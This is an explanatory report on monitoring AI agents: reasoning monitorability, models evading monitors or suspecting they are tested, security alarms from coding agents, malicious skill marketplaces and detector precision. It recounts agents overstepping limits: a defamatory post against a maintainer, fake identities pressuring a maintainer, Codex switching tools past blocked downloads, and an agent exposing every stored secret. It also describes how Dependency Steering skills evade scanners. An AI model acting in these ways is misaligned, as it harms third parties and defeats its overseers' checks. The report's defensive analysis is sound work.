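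OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it breaks rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, which weakens the comparison because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Another test avoided this problem by counting attacks on a planted target. Astra made none, while Sol made substantial attacks in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. But Astra may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Exame reports that in a later OpenAI study, which relied on models writing down such suspicions, six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions examined.

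The cause of the decline remains uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning of the kind that spoiled Baker and colleagues' monitor. The company also doubts that Astra's architecture explains the difference in controllability. The model reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats some internal computation. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

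Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, is another possible cause of higher controllability. The March study found that it reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's controllability rose during this stage of training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can both increase controllability. It also reports that better base models, and models with certain changes of architecture, can do more without written reasoning. Controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning are both imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect models' reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

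The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits that forecast. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Whether to show the reasoning to the judge

AISI found a case in which a judge missed far more violations when it was also given the agent's reasoning. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the violations when given the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning.

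One explanation is that the reasoning led the judge to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged. OpenAI saw this happen in one of its sabotage tests, where a monitor with the full trajectory accepted Astra's description of a harmful change as a permitted test. AISI raises another possibility, that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective. The judge may also have become less likely to flag records in general, in which case its false positive rate would have fallen too. OpenAI does not explain the result or give the number of records.

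Although this single result doesn't outweigh the comparisons in which reasoning helped, it makes Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier easier to defend. But a monitor for sandbagging has almost no evidence without the agent's reasoning.

A designer can use both approaches by running one judge on the actions alone and another on everything, including the agent's reasoning, and raising an alarm if either flags the case. The pair can't miss more harmful cases than the better judge does alone, so in AISI's exercise it would have missed at most 19%. However, the pair will tend to raise more false alarms. If each judge flags 5% of harmless cases, the two could together flag up to 10%.

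Many defenders can't read a model's full reasoning because they use the model through its provider and receive only summaries. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

Nearly all of these comparisons also involve a model that knowingly misbehaves, by cheating, sabotaging or underperforming. They offer little evidence about an agent fooled by the thief's backup skill, since its reasoning would repeat the skill's false explanation.

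## Why ordinary agents set off behavioural alarms

When an agent's reasoning repeats a skill's false explanation, a defender can still look at what the agent did. But this helps only if harmless agents behave differently from harmful ones. By the summer of 2026, coding agents were common enough among programmers that security companies could check this on their customers' computers. They found that agents doing ordinary work often set off rules written to catch intruders.

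### Which program started which

When one program starts another, the operating system records which was the parent and which the child. Security specialists call this record process lineage. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks and defences, describes in *Process Lineage Analysis* how defenders examine a program's ancestors and siblings, along with details such as how long each one ran and in what order they started. It gives the example of preventing Microsoft Word from starting any program outside an approved location.

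Lineage was a good signal because most programs have a narrow job. People use Word to write documents, so Word rarely needs to open a command shell, and when it does, a malicious document is a likely explanation. The strength of this kind of evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{event} \mid \text{attack})}{\Pr(\text{event} \mid \text{harmless work})}.$$

Word almost never opens a shell in normal use, so when it does, that is strong evidence of an attack. The same event is almost no evidence when it comes from a coding agent, because agents open shells all day to start installers, browsers, scripts and network tools.

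According to *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), suspicious activity that a user knew nothing about used to be a strong sign that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now an agent may have done it through the user's account without the user noticing, so investigators have to rule that out first.

The security company Elastic describes a case from July 2026 that its analysts could not settle. On a developer's Mac, shells started by Claude Code sent a password to a web address belonging to a free tunnelling service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. They then downloaded figures from the application behind that address. The same session opened another tunnel and installed a background task to keep the connection running after a restart. Elastic concludes that the records fit both an intruder trying to keep remote access and a developer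 who wanted to check a private dashboard from elsewhere. Tracing the shells back to the program that started them didn't help, because it led to a trusted program in either case.

### A week of alarms at Sophos

In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the British security company Sophos examined seven days of records from its customers' Windows computers in June 2026. It looked at rules that fired on programs started by coding agents, directly or through other programs. Of the alarms that blocked an action, counted by the number of machines affected, 56.2% concerned credential access, meaning attempts to get at stored passwords or keys, and 28.8% concerned running code in ways that attackers often use.

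The rule that caused the most credential alarms fires when a program decrypts login data saved by a web browser. GStack, a popular collection of skills, does this so that an agent can operate the browser for its user. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the alarm was justified, because a thief would do the same thing.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download a genuine installer for the programming language Python from Python's official website. It first used certutil, a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second Windows utility, bitsadmin, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that changing tools after a failure used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely.

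Other rules record activity without blocking it. For these rules, the largest categories were evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), which is the traffic malware uses to receive orders from its operator. Agents' network requests and complicated typed commands can resemble both.

These percentages show which kinds of rule agents set off, but not how often. Sophos doesn't give the number of alarms or machines, or say how many agents worked all week without setting off a rule, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate. Sophos also could not confirm that every action was harmless. For example, the coding agent Cursor tried to add a script that would run whenever the computer started, but Sophos did not have the script's contents. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) calls the data "a narrow window on one vendor's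 fleet".

### What investigators found behind the alarms

Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells automated investigation of security alerts, and gives the totals that Sophos leaves out. About 73,000 of some 16.9 million alerts from many companies involved AI tools. Fishbein classes 94.1% of those 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as unsafe use of AI without an attacker, and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks.

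The official installer for Anthropic's desktop application falsely set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several companies. None of the real attacks in this collection came from a company's own agent. The ones Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait. Because the analysis started from alerts, it may have missed agents that did an attacker's work without setting one off.

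Older rules like these look at programs and commands, usually without knowing what the user asked for. A detector that reads the whole trajectory should do better. Snowflake, a cloud data company, built one that examines the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and ran it on the company's own sessions. It then reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
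|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 unsettled sessions are classified. Most of the flagged work was legitimate, such as security reviews, permission checks and technical fixes. The detector's confidence poorly predicted which sessions were dangerous. Reviewers needed to know who had set the objective and whether that person had the authority to set it.

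Snowflake says these figures do not represent accuracy in normal use, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. Snowflake is also a vendor describing its own data. It doesn't report a review of the sessions the detector didn't flag, so the figures don't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed or what share of harmless ones it flagged.

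### The search through 98,380 skills

The largest search for malicious skills had a similar problem. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting 98,380 skills from two online marketplaces in January 2026 and narrowing them down in three steps.

The first step was a static scan for 14 patterns from known attacks, such as instructions to override the user or code that reads access keys. Simple text-matching rules checked the scripts, and GPT-5.2 helped read the written instructions. The scan left 4,287 candidates.

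The researchers then ran every candidate several times in a sandbox that contained fake keys, with a 60-second limit. They looked for runtime indicators, such as a skill sending out the fake keys, contacting an address its documentation didn't mention, or unexpectedly gaining administrator rights. At least one indicator appeared for 762 skills. Two researchers examined the code and logs of all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

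| Stage | Skills | Share confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Showed a runtime indicator | 762 | 20.6% |

Running the skills made the search much more precise, but about four in five skills with a runtime indicator still weren't confirmed as malicious. Most of these 605 skills were legitimate tools whose work involves security, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. A password manager has to read passwords, so it may produce the same indicator as a skill that steals them. A smaller group contained dormant or unfinished code that did nothing harmful during the test.

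Concealment may separate the two groups better than any single action. Liu and colleagues found that 73.2% of the malicious skills did something a reader could not have inferred from their public description, most often contacting an undisclosed address. They argue that honest developers have no reason to hide what a skill does. However, honest developers also write incomplete documentation, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 605 had undisclosed behaviour.

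### Why a small false positive rate is not small enough

Only about one skill in 630 was confirmed as malicious, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will mostly raise false alarms. Axelsson explained this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small computer network. He assumed the network generated a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 records in a million would be evidence of an attack.

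If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags just one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms will still be false. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, with the same false positive rate, its precision falls only from 67% to 58%. The false positive rate affects precision far more because it applies to nearly all the records.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would need at least 50% precision. He thought even this standard was lenient, because research on power stations and paper mills suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He acknowledged that nobody had done such experiments in computer security. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still did not clearly understand what a low false alarm rate means.

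The same calculation works for skills. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}.$$

At a base rate of 0.16%, a marketplace of 100,000 skills contains 160 malicious ones and 99,840 harmless ones. The table applies the error rates from the developers' tests of SkillDetonate and Runtime Skill Audit to this marketplace. SkillDetonate's rates are rounded.

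| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% recall, 2% false positive rate | 155 | 1,997 | 7.2% |
| 88% recall, 8% false positive rate | 141 | 7,987 | 1.7% |

Precision reaches 50% when the detector flags as many malicious skills as harmless ones, which means that $br = (1-b)f$. With 97% recall,

$$f = \frac{br}{1-b} = \frac{0.0016 \times 0.97}{0.9984} \approx 0.0016.$$

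The detector could therefore flag no more than about 0.16% of harmless skills, or one in 640, which is about a thirteenth of the 2% in the table. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 7.2% to 7.4%.

Showing that a detector is this accurate would also take a much larger test. A developer would need to check about 1,900 harmless skills without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 0.16%. The tests behind the 2% and 8% figures used 50 harmless skills each.

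A high precision score from a balanced test can be misleading for the same reason. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their method, but half of the 300 skills in that test were malicious. They had also drawn the malicious half from skills the method had already confirmed as malicious.

The problem may be worse for a monitor that watches agents. Axelsson predicted that faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions, making attacks an even smaller share of the total. Agents add to the number of records, because a single session can produce hundreds of events, as one did in the AgentSight test.

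### How uncertain the base rate is

The 0.16% figure includes only skills the researchers confirmed as malicious, so the real share is probably higher. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. A 60-second sandbox run can also miss an attack that starts only on a particular date or in a company's live systems.

To estimate how many they had missed, Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged that 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained "dormant triggers", code that would act only under conditions the sandbox had not met.

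This last figure is hard to interpret. Nobody saw these skills do anything malicious, and harmless software also contains a lot of code that runs only under certain conditions, yet the paper calls the skills dormant malware in one place and potential threats in another. The result also fits poorly with the finding that most of the 605 skills were harmless tools, because more than half of 605 is over 7% of the 4,130 candidates, compared with 4.9% in the sample.

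The estimate could also be too high for some purposes. One publisher, who imitated well-known brands, produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Without that publisher, the base rate would have been about 0.07%.

| Assumption | Base rate | Precision at 97% recall, 2% false positives | Precision at 88% recall, 8% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills, without the largest publisher | 0.07% | 3% | 1% |
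| All confirmed skills | 0.16% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus the estimated missed attacks | 0.24% | 10% | 3% |
| Plus every skill with a dormant trigger | 4.2% | 68% | 32% |

In the first three rows, the large majority of alarms are still false. The more accurate detector becomes fairly reliable in the last row, but only if nearly every skill with a dormant trigger is malicious, which seems unlikely. These rates don't measure how often users install malicious skills, because each skill counts equally regardless of its popularity.

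### The same arithmetic for text scanners

The formula applies to any detector, whatever kind of evidence it uses. At a base rate of 0.16% and the error rates in Guo and colleagues' test, fewer than one in a hundred alarms from Sentry's scanner with a language model would be correct. VirusTotal missed most of the malicious skills in that test but flagged very few harmless ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

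Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with real marketplace skills. They calculated that even if Cisco's scanner, using fixed rules, caught every malicious skill, at most 1.1% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

At a low base rate, precision is therefore highest for the detector with the highest ratio of recall to false positive rate, whether it reads text or watches behaviour. At a base rate of 0.16%, a detector needs a ratio of about 624 to reach 50% precision. The ratio is 48.5 for the better behavioural detector above and about 4 for Sentry's scanner.

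A marketplace can combine a text scan with a runtime check, as Liu's team did, but the second check will be less accurate than its overall error rate suggests. Of the 4,130 candidates that the team never confirmed, 605 (14.6%) showed a runtime indicator. The text scan had already removed most of the easy cases, and a tool that handles passwords is likely to trigger both methods.

### When the alarm is right anyway

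Many of these alarms correctly flag a dangerous action even though no attacker was present. In one case Fishbein describes, an agent that needed a single access token copied every secret in the Mac's password store into a temporary file to get it, briefly exposing all of the user's passwords. Sophos argues that some rules should keep firing on such actions because they are dangerous whether a person or an agent carries them out.

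If alarms set off by unsafe use count as correct, the share of correct alarms in Fishbein's data rises from 0.02% to about 5.8%. This matters to a company that wants to control what its agents do, but there are still about 16 false alarms for each correct one.

Companies can also remove much of the noise by changing a few rules. At one company in Fishbein's data, a single rule produced 55% of all the alerts the system had labelled critical, by firing on a coding agent that was setting up its working environment. Sophos has already adjusted a rule, more than five years old, that looked for a style of command once typical of malware and now common among agents.

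Elastic advises analysts not to close an alarm just because Claude or Cursor was the parent program. Ignoring everything that a trusted coding agent starts would be simpler, but it would also hide a hijacked agent. Elastic instead treats the programs that an agent starts as background information and keeps its most urgent alarms for serious outcomes, such as exposed passwords, tunnels into the computer and tasks that survive a restart.

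Limiting alarms to a few serious effects can raise precision even if it lowers recall. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a hypothetical detector that caught only half of them but flagged 0.05% of the harmless ones would have a precision of about 62%.

Information about permission can also reduce false alarms. Snowflake reports another trial with about 6,000 sessions from employees who attack systems to test them. The detector initially found risky activity by every one of these employees, but raised no alerts once it took into account what they were authorised to do. In about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had stopped a process for everyone using a shared workspace. The other two were for normal software development.

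This result looks much better than the 21 confirmed sessions out of 610, but the two precision figures aren't comparable because the engineers' trial counted people instead of sessions, and Snowflake doesn't say how many engineers took part. Three language models reviewed the trajectories that the detector had passed, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake doesn't report how many dangerous trajectories this review found.

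The precision a defender needs also depends on what happens after an alarm. The better detector in the earlier calculation would flag about 2,150 of 100,000 skills. If each took ten minutes to check, a marketplace could review them all in about 360 hours, and would need to check each version of a skill only once. But a company that monitors its agents gets new alarms every day. Fishbein found that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. He suggests running agents in an isolated environment, where they can reach less and investigators can more easily tell their actions from the user's.

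## Harm that leaves no distinctive behaviour

Isolating an agent protects its user's files, but the agent can still harm anyone it can write to. In February 2026, an agent running in an isolated virtual machine published a personal attack on a programmer who had turned down its code. The agent did not steal anything or break into any system. The argument for watching behaviour depends on a given harm requiring certain effects on a computer, as stealing a password does. But publishing a blog post has the same effects on a computer whether the post is fair or defamatory.

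Better alarm rules can't catch this kind of harm, because the log contains nothing unusual for a rule to match. The defender needs other evidence, and the right kind depends on why the agent's actions looked normal. The harm may be in the words of a message, or it may reach the victim later through someone else's decision. It may be visible only across many sessions. It may also occur only under a condition that no test reproduces, or consist of something the agent failed to do.

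### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. Maintainers review the changes others propose. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands the changes is involved. When an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, closing the request was routine.

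The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published an 1,100-word post. It accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh reports that the post also presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised. Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual but believes a similar one would work today against the right person.

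A log of these actions would have shown web searches, visits to public pages, a new text file and an upload to the agent's own website. SkillDetonate's confidentiality rule would not have applied, because the agent used public information, not files marked as sensitive.

Shambaugh assembled a partial log from the agent's public activity on GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and it published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh regards the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but the timing is not evidence of whether its operator had told it to retaliate.

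The operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement that Shambaugh published, described telling the agent to set up a website, blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh reports that the operator also denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator has an obvious interest in avoiding blame, but if the account is accurate, the agent had permission to publish posts, and a monitor that compared the upload with the operator's instructions would probably have allowed it.

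Permission to blog about code arguably doesn't extend to attacking a reviewer's character, but a monitor could apply that limit only by reading the post. The post named an individual and made confident claims about his private motives, which are clear warning signs. But a detector that flagged every public accusation would also have flagged one of Shambaugh's follow-up posts, in which he criticises the news site Ars Technica, where a reporter had published quotes attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The detector would have to check the facts behind each accusation to tell whether it was justified. A simpler safeguard is to hold any post about a named person until the operator has read it, but this operator did not want to be consulted.

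### Fake identities and a pressured maintainer

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The runs used several models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press a maintainer into approving it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the agent researched the project's maintainers. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

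AISI knows of no real-world harm from these actions, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

A monitor would have learned much more from an action log here than in Shambaugh's case. The agent created a GitHub account on the live internet, which the exercise did not allow, so a monitor that knew the limits of the exercise could have flagged this before the agent wrote to anyone. The monitor would also have seen from the log that one agent was operating several identities. Someone reading only the messages could not have established this, because each message might have come from a genuine contributor.

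But the maintainer had no access to that record. The maintainer saw strangers arguing for a proposed change, which is common in open-source projects, and the only remaining protection was to read the code. AISI was better placed to notice because it was running the agents. Britain's AI minister told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly", although its technical paper dates the activity from 25 to 28 July.

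### How persuasive an agent's messages can be

This maintainer refused, but other people may be easier to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

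In another experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

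A log of such a conversation would contain a series of sent messages, and long, fast replies would not stand out because chatbots normally write that way. Checking the claims would expose false ones, but accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. Complaints from the people being persuaded would also be a poor warning sign, because the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

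The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody asked them to approve code or hand over a password, so the figures don't show how often an agent would succeed at that. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. This is reassuring about lasting political influence, but less so about a single decision, such as approving malicious code, because the maintainer only has to be persuaded once.

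### Harm that arrives through someone else

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. Coding agents now choose many of these packages. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied malicious skills that bias the choice, so that an agent doing honest work recommends a package that an attacker controls. They call this Dependency Steering. (Theirs is a different team from the one that searched 98,380 marketplace skills.)

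An agent that follows such a skill may do nothing more than write a package's name into a program, which coding agents do constantly. The damage comes when a developer installs the package, perhaps days later and on another computer.

Liu and colleagues measured how often a skill $S$ had the intended effect:

$$\text{THR}(S) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \Pr\left[P \in \text{Deps}(M(S,q))\right].$$

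Here $Q$ is a set of ordinary programming requests, $M(S,q)$ is the model's answer to request $q$ with the skill loaded, $\text{Deps}$ lists the packages named in that answer, and $P$ is the attacker's package. The result is the average share of answers that include the package. For five open-weight models, this share ranged from 35% to 100% on one set of requests and from 21% to 62% on another, which was based on popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The researchers used only harmless packages and mainly measured what the models wrote, so the figures are not rates of successful break-ins.

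They then gave eight detectors five of these skills, one developed against each model.

| Detector | Method | Result for all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | static scan | missed |
| SkillRisk | static scan | missed |
| SkillCheck (Repello AI) | static scan | rated low risk |
| Snyk Agent Red Teaming | language model or agent | caught |
| Cisco's scanner with GPT-4.1 | language model | missed |
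| SkillCheck (Mondoo) | patterns and a trained classifier | missed |
| SkillProbe | several agents | missed |
| SandyClaw | sandbox run | caught |

The last row suggests that behavioural detectors may see some of the steps that lead to this kind of harm. SandyClaw, a commercial product from Permiso Security, runs a skill and records the model's actions, network requests and changes to files. The damage to a developer happens outside such a run, but the run may include the first step towards it, when an agent chooses an unfamiliar package.

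The result is weaker evidence for watching behaviour over judging text than it looks. SandyClaw also uses GPT-4.1 to analyse what it records, and Liu and colleagues think this may have contributed to its success. One detector in the language-model group also caught all five skills. The comparison included no harmless skills, so it gives no false positive rate. That rate matters because a company's genuine skill may also tell agents to prefer the company's own package. When the researchers revised a skill using the detectors' feedback, Snyk's tool no longer flagged it and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious.

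Checking the recommended packages themselves could settle more cases. Before anyone installs a package, a defender can look up how long it has existed, who publishes it and how many people use it. Running the package in a sandbox can also reveal theft or sabotage, as it can for any other code.

Showing that the skill was to blame is harder. As with information flow, one run cannot show influence, because models sometimes invent package names without any malicious prompting. With ordinary skills, one small model named nonexistent packages at a rate of 32% on one set of requests. A tester would have to repeat many requests with and without the skill, much as SkillSentry does with its paired runs, and look for any package that becomes much more common when the skill is present. The tester would not need to know in advance which package the attacker chose.

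### Harm that shows only in many sessions

An agent that clicks a button on a website may be helping a user test the site, or it may be working for a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating false clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, uses this example to explain a monitoring system that Anthropic introduced in October 2024, when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. OpenAI's trajectory monitor looks for harm built from acceptable steps within one piece of work, but with a click farm, any single piece of work may not contain enough evidence to reveal the harm.

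Pooling helps because weak evidence can add up. Suppose that a certain kind of click is 1.1 times as likely from a click farm as from an honest tester. One such click is nearly worthless as evidence. If the clicks were independent, a hundred of them would be

$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$$

times as likely from the click farm. Clicks by one user are not independent, because an honest tester may also repeat the same action all day, so the true figure would be much lower. And if each click is equally likely from both, only the number, timing or targets of the clicks can separate the two.

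A conventional classifier throws this information away by reducing each interaction to a score. A thousand clicks that each score as harmless add up to a harmless record. Anthropic's system keeps a description of each interaction instead:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
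2. A model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user. Hundreds fit into a single prompt, although the original interactions would not.
3. It writes a report on the user's overall activity, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
4. A member of Anthropic's safeguards team reads the reports that look serious, then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

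One summary might describe how the user had an agent click an advertisement on a certain page. The report on hundreds of such summaries can show that the user did nothing else. The citations matter because the second model is not given the original interactions, so an error in the first round could end up in the final report.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the individual summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the team also measured precision and recall for whole users, but give no figures. They describe the reports as highly reliable, but this is the developer's own assessment of an early system.

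The model may also flag harms that its instructions don't list, as it did when users tried to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from what known testers did, the most harmful activity the team had seen was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The post uses click farms to explain the reasoning behind the system, but does not report that the system caught one.

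The system reads prompts and answers as well as actions, so its success would not be evidence for watching behaviour over judging content. It adds a wider view, but only of what is in the company's records. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so, as Shambaugh notes, no one company had the full picture. Pooling also means a company processes far more of its users' work. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text, and it uses the harm ratings to limit what people read.

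### Harm that waits for a condition

A harmful skill can pass every test because the condition that triggers its harm hasn't arisen. It may do harm only after a certain date, for instance, or only on a company's live systems. A sandbox run that doesn't meet the condition will record only ordinary behaviour.

More runs help when the harm occurs some of the time. If it appears in a share $p$ of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance that $n$ tasks all pass without it is

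$$(1-p)^n.$$

On the least affected model, Dependency Steering worked for about 21% of the Stack Overflow requests. A tester who tried five such requests would have roughly a 30% chance of never seeing the attacker's package, or about 9% with ten requests.

Longer testing doesn't help if the sandbox's clock never reaches the date, because $p$ in the same formula is then zero throughout the test. After 300 runs without the harm, a tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 1% of tasks, but only for tasks and surroundings like those in the test.

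Reading the package helps here because a script that waits for a date will often contain a line that checks the date. Such a line is weak evidence of malice, but testers can use it to work out which condition to recreate. They can't recreate conditions that nobody has thought of, so the defender also has to monitor the agent during real work and be able to stop it when the harm begins.

### Harm by omission

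An agent can also do damage by leaving something out. Suppose a company uses an agent to review software updates, and the agent opens a notice about a serious security flaw but doesn't mention it in its report. The log shows that the agent read the notice and wrote a report, just as it would if the agent had passed the warning on. Every sentence in the report may be true, so a detector that reads only the report will find nothing wrong either.

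Sometimes an instruction leads to the omission, as in the "maintenance" skill, and a scanner can flag that instruction. If the agent leaves out the warning by mistake or because of a goal of its own, there may be no instruction to find.

A reader can detect the omission only by knowing what the report should have contained. A second reader, human or machine, can compare the report with the notices the agent opened. This takes more work than scanning for forbidden content, because the reader must judge which details were important enough to include. An evaluator can avoid some of that judgement by planting known warnings in test material and counting how many reach the user. If the agent passes on 45 of 50, it has left out 10%, though the count does not show whether it was careless or deliberate. Repeating the test without a particular skill would show whether the skill contributed to the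 omissions.

A monitor can enforce a duty to warn only if there is a deadline, as with the rule about closing incident tickets. Requiring the warning before anyone installs the update gives the monitor a definite moment to check. Without such a check, nobody may notice the omission until someone exploits the flaw. An investigator can then trace it only if the company has kept both the agent's report and the notice that the agent read.
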